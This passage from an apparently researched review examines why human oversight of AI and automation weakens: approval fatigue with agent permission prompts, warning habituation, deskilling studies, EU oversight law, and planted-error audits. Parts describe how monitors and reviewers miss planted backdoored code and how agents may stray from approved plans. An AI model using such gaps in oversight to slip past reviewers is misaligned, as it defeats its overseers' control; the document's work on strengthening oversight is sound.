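The table shows how much this missing number matters. Its assumption that testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session comes from the overall rejection rate among ordinary users. The last three rows show different ways the catch rate could reach 5%.

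| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late: more reluctant to refuse | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late: refuses harmless commands as often as before | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late: reads 29% as many prompts | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

Testers who still refuse harmless commands as often as before have lost most of their sensitivity. The last row describes approval fatigue most directly. These testers judge the commands they read as well as ever, but they read far fewer. To identify them, researchers would also need to record how long each prompt stayed on the screen, since nobody can read a long command in half a second.

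In Yan's experiment with people who don't work in software, one group of 34 supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands, and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them. Participants blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Treating these averages as one person's results gives a d' (ability to tell the two kinds of action apart) of about 1.8 and a c (bias toward approving) of about 0.7.

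These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language and gave details such as the recipient or the amount. Participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something the assistant shouldn't have done, so they had little chance to learn that refusals were rarely necessary. The unwanted actions were also less serious, since an unrequested lounge pass is a much smaller problem than a command that could destroy someone's files.

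Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in this experiment. Another 35 participants first set rules for whether the assistant should allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unnecessary actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed to begin with. Setting the rules may also have made participants feel already protected.

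### Warnings that people stop noticing

Research on computer security warnings is older and includes studies that followed the same people over time. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens with repetition. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and when its text then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. A follow-up in 2014 found that showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed to about a third. Both results resemble Anthropic's, although they measure whether people noticed a change rather than whether they refused a command.

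For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues built an app store and asked students to download and rate three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and used a quiz to make sure they knew this. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of about five warnings a day.

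At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing, with new colours, symbols or animations.

The students still knew which permissions were risky but used that knowledge less often. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at an average of 6.0 out of 7, against 2.0 for the safe ones. They may also have learned that ignoring a warning had no bad consequences, but that was equally true for both groups, so the 21-point difference between the groups suggests that habituation to a familiar-looking warning caused a large part of the decline.

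The decline was about as steep, per warning, as the one in Anthropic's experiment. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, 50 unchanging warnings would multiply the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.26. The odds for Anthropic's testers went from 0.17/0.83 to 0.05/0.95, which is also a factor of about 0.26. The closeness of the match must be partly luck, because the early testers had already seen some prompts and the late ones had seen 50 or more. Still, Anthropic's result is about what one would expect from earlier research.

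But the starting points were very different. The students began at 87% because they knew exactly what to look for, and about a third of the warnings included something on the forbidden list. The testers had no such list and saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, and people tend to miss rare targets.

Anthropic's experiment can't show whether people recover after a break, but the research on warnings can. Students in the app store were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings. In another experiment, which used brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over five days. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, concluded that experiments lasting one session are a reasonable guide to longer ones. Their evidence covers only a working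 week, so any conclusion about months of using an agent is a guess. A programmer who has stopped reading prompts by late afternoon would probably read some of them again the next morning, though fewer than a week earlier.

Some warnings work, even on a large scale. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People ignored only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They ignored 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with 33% of Firefox's. Firefox remembered exceptions users made, while Chrome showed its warning every time, so repetition may explain part of the difference. The warnings also differed in design, and Firefox's took more clicks to dismiss.

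The warnings about malicious software and fake websites were nearly always correct, but a warning about an insecure connection often meant only that someone had set up a website badly, so people may have had good reason to take it less seriously. A permission prompt gives them even less reason to stop than an insecure-connection warning, because in Manual mode it appears before most actions whether or not anything seems wrong.

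## Losing the skill that checking needs

A programmer who has stopped reading permission prompts out of complacency can start again as soon as there is a reason to. But a programmer who has forgotten what the commands do will gain little from reading the prompts until they relearn that skill.

People could be catching fewer errors because they have stopped looking or because they have lost the skill to spot them. One way to tell which is to warn them that a piece of work contains an error and see whether they find it. Someone who had only stopped looking should do about as well as before, while someone who has lost the skill will still miss errors even when they look closely.

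### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice an overseer needs. Her main subject was industrial plants, where an experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with very few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and then overcorrects, so the output swings around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

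Knowledge fades too. People can quickly recall what they use often, and Bainbridge thought this sort of knowledge develops only when people use it and see whether it works. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Calling a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor may be equally out of practice.

In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Her argument therefore applies to newcomers who never learn a skill as well as experts who lose it.

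The studies she cited on manual control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, which shows how much skill matters. They didn't follow the same operators through years of monitoring, so they don't show how fast the skill fades. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same argument about AI. It asks when a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years would lose the ability to sense a strategic omission, but it has no data on such lawyers.

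### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

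The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

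This detection rate is the share of patients who have adenomas multiplied by the catch rate, which is the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas, so the catch rate is unknown. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, the catch rate fell from 71% to 56%. But if the catch rate stayed at 71% and the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40% to about 32%, the published figures would be the same.

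The patients did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have recorded them, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also had no comparison centres that carried on without AI over the same months.

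The results of examinations done with AI in the later period are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a smaller share than before the system arrived. If the doctors had only become lax on days without AI, one would expect them to do at least as well as before on days with it. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that routine exposure to AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, and that this has made AI look more useful in randomized trials than it is.

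The rate fell much more for the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than for the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

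Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI, so it would be surprising if they had lost the ability to recognise an adenoma within a few months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible, which sounds more like complacency. Records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel might have helped settle this, but the researchers didn't have them.

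### Replies and later studies

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, proposed that doctors were reallocating their skills. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. If so, some other part of the doctor's work should have improved. The study provides little evidence on this, although the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

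In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

Mori also worked on *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. It recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide before using AI, while using it and after stopping. In those three periods, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced ones. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a drop as large as the main Polish estimate, but not a smaller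 one.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. A quick recovery would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. But the Norwegian study didn't test the doctors without AI during the middle period, so it can't show that they had lapsed at all. It also left out the smallest polyps, and the less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

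A Japanese hospital is a closer parallel to the Polish centres because it installed AI in only half its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in detection over three years in the rooms without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better. The study covered a single hospital, and three years of extra practice could have offset a loss of skill.

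In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, according to a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). One interpretation is that the AI's marks drew doctors' attention to trivial growths. That would be a problem with how doctors search while the AI is on, and it could happen without any loss of skill.

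In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing and concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Taken together, the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese results make a weak case that experienced endoscopists lose their skill.

### Learning with an assistant

Learning is easier to study than skill loss, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI and test them the same day. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, done for Anthropic with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

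Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small coding tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, though the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 given in the paper would put the other group at about 65%. The difference in scores was statistically significant (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

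Screen recordings showed how people in the AI group had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
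| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. However, the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. Still, the lowest scores came from people who had the assistant do the checking.

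The gap between the AI group and the others was largest on the quiz's debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but the debugging questions directly test the skill needed to check AI-written code.

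Losing familiarity with the work is a smaller loss, but it also matters to someone checking it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers asked 55 students to recall a line of the code they had just submitted. Of those who had worked without AI, 85% recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

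Learning with AI can either weaken or improve people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together trials with both results. Bastani and colleagues had about a thousand high school students practise mathematics. Those with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable harm in the exam. In another trial, with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant improved later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after a week.

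An older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), also found no harm. Beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did about as well without it as those who had never had it, right after the training and a week later. Much of the variation between these studies probably comes from how much of the thinking people did themselves, since they tend to learn less when the AI supplies the answer and more when it explains or hints. But as Fan points out, the trials randomly assigned the type of assistance and not how hard people thought, so this explanation is unproven.

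### Skills lost and skills never gained

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling together. Deskilling is the erosion of an ability someone already has. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have built it. Mis-skilling is learning bad habits from an AI's mistakes.

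The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because it includes randomized experiments. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were competent at Python, but Trio was new to all of them, so a low score meant they hadn't learned it. The same was true of the students in the mathematics trial. These experiments show that some kinds of help can prevent learning over an hour or a few lessons, but not that someone who learns more slowly with AI never catches up.

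Longer records fit the same pattern but are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had reached elite contests. Elite programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, or programmers who relied on it too heavily may never have qualified. Self-selection also complicates the results of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

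There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite aviation research showing that heavy use of automation has diminished pilots' manual flying skills. That supports Bainbridge's point about taking over the controls, but noticing an autopilot's mistake is a different skill from flying by hand. The four-week study of people judging claims, mentioned earlier, measured a decline in something close to error-finding, but it had no comparison group.

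A better test would use the kinds of errors that AI systems make. Researchers could randomly assign experienced workers to do a task with or without AI for several months, then have everyone check the same AI-written work without AI, after telling them it contains planted errors. The warning should restore the attention of people who had only become complacent, so if the AI group still found fewer errors, that would be good evidence of lost skill. A parallel trial with newcomers could show whether those who use AI ever reach the level of colleagues trained without it.

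Keeping the comparison group away from AI for that long would be difficult. In the first pilot of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even though the session lasted only about an hour.

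## Keeping human oversight working

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human supervision. This protects people only if the supervisor still looks for mistakes and can recognise them, and few of the rules include a way to check whether this is the case.

### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

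When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses half of the false matches and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the false matches will get past both. The benefit shrinks if one can see the other's verdict, because people often check a reliable colleague's work less carefully.

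Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports. In its *AI Act update*, the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, and 2030 as the final deadline for certain systems used by public authorities.

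The article sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are hard to apply to a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but it's harder to show that someone would press it in time. The duty concerning automation bias is even harder to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Knowing about the bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

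### Green's objection

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve them all. Green argues that giving employees discretion to overrule the algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police thought that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. In some studies, explanations of an algorithm's output made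 people trust wrong recommendations more, although policymakers hope that explanations will help people understand the output and be meaningfully involved in decisions.

Green's larger complaint is that oversight rules make flawed tools look safe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion. Oversight can also shift blame onto the people using the tool. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators.

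Some regulators treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human is rubber-stamping its decisions. Green objects that people's overrides tend to make decisions worse. The override rate is also a poor measure of vigilance. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and an overseer rejects 100, at least 80 of those rejections are mistakes.

He proposes that agencies explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

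### Replies to Green

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the criticism but call the evidence mixed. In some studies, operators caught a system's errors, and other studies have identified conditions that help. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

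Sterz and colleagues suggest that oversight reduces risk when the overseer has the power to change the outcome, knows enough to see what needs changing, has enough self-control to act, and wants to do the job. An overseer can lack self-control because of the job itself. For example, watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.

The two sides partly agree. Green doesn't want to leave decisions to machines, and *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also criticizes current rules but still considers human oversight necessary. Green makes a strong case that lawmakers shouldn't assume oversight works. His claim that oversight rules encourage governments to adopt bad tools is plausible, but it depends on examples, and some of those governments might have adopted the tools anyway.

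Whether oversight works therefore has to be determined separately for each tool and each group of overseers. There is little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field made up mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments. This limits what anyone can conclude about nearly all the remedies below.

### Planted errors in airport security

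An employer can plant known mistakes in people's work to test whether they still catch them. Many airports do this with software that adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots something suspicious presses a button, and the software reveals at once whether it added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without it. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these items must take further training.

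Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of finding the smuggled item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their score on planted images.

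Scores on the planted items were better for ranking screeners than for predicting how many real threats each would catch. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items but a larger share of the planted ones, so an airport that treated the planted score as the real catch rate would overestimate how many threats its screeners catch.

Planting errors might also improve checking by making errors less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who searched for a T among L shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained one, with feedback after each, helped students find a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed rare, so the students hadn't simply become more willing to report a T.

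The benefit required a lot of extra time. In a later experiment with two possible targets, a quarter of all displays were planted, and the catch rate on the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. At the airport, only 2.9% of images contained a planted item. Planting at that rate can measure performance, but neither study shows how much it improves performance.

### An audit with 30 planted errors

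Suppose a company plants 30 errors in the AI-written reports that an employee checks. The employee should find about 24 if they catch 80% of errors, but only about 15 if their rate has slipped to 50%. The number will vary by chance, so the company decides to raise an alarm if the employee finds 19 or fewer.

If the employee catches each error with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm is the sum of the binomial probabilities from 0 to 19:

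P(alarm) = Σ C(30, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 19

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 30. The third column of the table shows the results. The last column shows the results if ten of the planted errors are so obviously fake that the employee always spots them.

| Catch rate on realistic errors | Expected finds if all 30 are realistic | Chance of an alarm if all 30 are realistic | Chance of an alarm if ten are obvious fakes |
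|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 3% | under 1% |
| 70% | 21 | 27% | 2% |
| 60% | 18 | 71% | 13% |
| 50% | 15 | 95% | 41% |

If the planted errors are realistic, the audit usually detects a large decline and seldom flags someone who still catches 80% of errors, but it often misses a smaller decline. If the audit used only ten planted errors and flagged anyone who found five or fewer, it would wrongly flag about 3% of people who still catch 80%, but would detect a fall to 50% only 62% of the time.

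Repeating the audit leads to more false accusations. An employee who consistently catches 80% of errors has about a 27% chance of at least one alarm in 12 monthly audits. The company should therefore respond to an alarm with a second audit. Planting 30 errors at the airport's rate of 2.9% would require about 1,000 reports, or a month's work for someone who checks 50 a day.

Thirty errors are too few to rank employees. At the airport, it took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. With 30 images, reliability would be only about 0.43, according to the usual formula for shorter tests and based on the first six months, when 93 images were needed to reach 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching that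 level took between 159 and 324 images.

The company should also count how often the employee objects to reports that are correct. The airport data had no usable false alarm rate because screeners also reject bags for innocent reasons, such as an oversized bottle of shampoo.

### When plants don't resemble real errors

The last column of the table is plausible. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* In 34% of cases, the item looked physically wrong or the scenario was unrealistic. Some guns seemed to pass through another object, and others lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide one. The problem affected 65% of images with an item added to loose things in a tray, but only 8% of those with an item added to a bag.

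Screeners may learn to look for such signs instead of weapons. In the example audit, an employee who catches half of the realistic errors and all ten fakes would average 20 finds and usually pass. Scores can also rise over time because people remember the planted items. The airport's average catch rate rose over the four years, even though it replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

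Planting realistic errors may not help reviewers find other kinds of error. In the letter experiments, some students searched for both T and O but saw only one of them in the planted displays. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Similarly, if a law firm plants spelling mistakes in AI-drafted contracts, its reviewers may find spelling mistakes but miss an absent liability clause.

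The most important errors to plant may be those that give no obvious sign. In an experiment with 36 people supervising a coding agent, *Looks Fine to Me* found that participants who missed silent defects were often very confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. Planting only errors that make a program crash would not have revealed this weakness.

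Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who see threats only when software adds them to images of bags may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the software added nothing to it. Airports can counter this habit with covert tests, which use real objects.

Planted errors can also show how well a whole chain of checks works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as code with a hidden way in for attackers, throughout the work of AI agents at leading AI companies, then measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of agent activity, so even excellent reviewers would miss nearly everything that a monitor failed to send them. If a monitor sends reviewers 60 of 100 planted flaws and they recognise 80% of those, 52 flaws get through, although a test of the reviewers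 alone would show that they catch 80%.

People can score low without having become complacent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites trials in which scientists reviewed papers containing deliberate errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly. These people were checking human work, so a reliable machine can't have dulled their attention. To identify a decline, a company needs a score from before it introduced AI or from a comparable group.

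### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A checker who sees the AI's answer first may stop looking for alternatives. Having the checker record a judgement before seeing the answer ensures some independent thought, and the checker can then look again wherever the two disagree.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of forcing people to think, in an experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction might well reject the most effective design.

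Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's can lead them to reject good advice. In a later study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and were not clearly better at telling good advice from bad. This fits the earlier finding that people give too little weight to advice once they have formed an opinion.

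How much extra work it takes to form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway, but a programmer who writes the whole program first loses the benefit of using the AI. Writing down beforehand what a correct result should look like, such as the expected total in a spreadsheet, might preserve some of the independence with less effort, but these experiments didn't test that.

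### Personal accountability

People may check more carefully if they have to answer for what they miss. This idea is popular, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. In Le and Kunz's study, which used imagined workplace scenarios, people who felt less accountable were more complacent, but feeling less accountable had only a small effect on how often they accepted errors.

Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends giving employees ownership of the work, with the AI helping on tasks they still sign off. He argues that people stop paying attention when checking feels like filling in boxes. But employers' incentives may discourage careful checking. For example, someone whose bonus depends on the number of loans processed has a reason to agree with the AI. In a survey of 230 American bank professionals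 reported in the same article, 27% named misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework.

Accountability rules can also discourage objections if objecting takes more work than accepting. Allegheny County requires staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but requires neither when they accept the algorithm's answer. Suppose a checker with a d' of 1.68 uses an unbiased criterion, which suits the job, and catches 80% of errors. If the paperwork makes a false alarm twice as bad for the checker, the checker's best criterion rises by ln(2)/1.68, or about 0.41. A checker who adopts it will catch only 67% of errors. Requiring a reason for a random sample of both approvals and rejections would avoid favoring either one.

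Holding overseers accountable is also unfair, and probably useless, when they couldn't have prevented the harm. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, a person who lacks the time or information to judge an output can't properly oversee it. Punishing that person after a failure may satisfy the public while leaving the next overseer in the same position. Green says something similar happened in Detroit.

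### Shorter and rotating duties

If checkers miss more errors because they get tired, shorter stretches of checking should help. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a ten-minute break or move to another task. The limit probably came from laboratory research on people keeping watch for long periods, because there was little evidence from baggage screening.

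*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) tested whether the limit was necessary. In the laboratory, one group of screeners worked for an hour without stopping while another took a break every 20 minutes. Both groups maintained their performance, and the breaks made no difference. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners worked for up to 60 minutes in a separate room. Their catch rate fell with time only when they had to inspect many images per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

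Workload also mattered in an earlier study of airport checkpoints. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, reports that when screeners were busy, their catch rate began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster. For people checking AI output, limiting the number of items per hour may therefore matter more than limiting hours worked. Either limit costs money because the employer needs more checkers, and frequent handovers waste time.

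Breaks can't do much about problems that aren't caused by tiredness. A checker who has learned over months that the system is nearly always right will still believe it after a break. Moving the work between teams might help, because newcomers haven't seen the long run of correct outputs. The consultant Leigh Coney, also quoted in American Banker, recommends this and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes. The article doesn't report a test of either idea. Newcomers also know less about the work, so they may notice an odd phrase but miss an error that only a specialist would recognise.

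### Regular practice without AI

Rest won't help people who have lost the skill to recognise errors, or never gained it. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox proposes that office workers regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without the autopilot, and that regulators require overseers to show that they can override a system. A team that works without AI one day in ten gives up about a tenth of the time AI saves it.

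The article presents no data on whether this works, and the colonoscopy studies had different results. Unaided detection fell at the Polish centres but not at the Japanese hospital, although doctors in both places kept doing many examinations without AI. Neither study varied the amount of practice, so they can't show how much is enough.

Unaided practice may also train the wrong skill. Drafting contracts by hand keeps a lawyer familiar with contracts, but reviewing AI drafts also requires noticing when fluent text leaves something out. Looking for planted errors in AI drafts, then seeing the answers, would train that skill more directly. Beginners still need unaided work to learn the job in the first place.

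### Fewer, larger decisions

A person who approves every action of an AI agent soon sees many nearly identical requests. Reviewing one plan instead of 50 commands gives the person fewer requests to get used to and shows how the steps fit together. But neither Anthropic's figures on rejected plans nor Yan's experiment with fewer prompts measured whether reviewing plans catches more harmful actions than reviewing each command.

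Approving one plan instead of each command can save effort. Someone who would have spent ten seconds on each of 50 commands could spend more than eight minutes on the plan without taking any longer overall. But a careless approval then lets everything through. The agent may also do something the plan didn't mention, or run a command whose effects nobody could have foreseen from the description. A company could reduce these risks by having software stop the agent when it departs from the approved plan, and by still requiring separate approval for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

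Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to send people only the uncertain cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one. The system goes ahead if the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. For some tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose from every possible answer. The cases people see are also more likely to need their attention, which should counter the tendency to miss rare errors. But people never see the cases in which the system's only proposed answer was wrong. Planting errors among the cases the system handles alone, or checking a random sample of them, would show how common these mistakes are.

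### Proving identity without noticing anything

Training people to recognise AI-generated text or pictures can make them better at it, but it doesn't make them more likely to wonder whether something is AI-generated. The training also becomes outdated as the models change, as happened with one of the expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study. A trained reader still has to notice something odd, and a good imitation may give no reason for suspicion.

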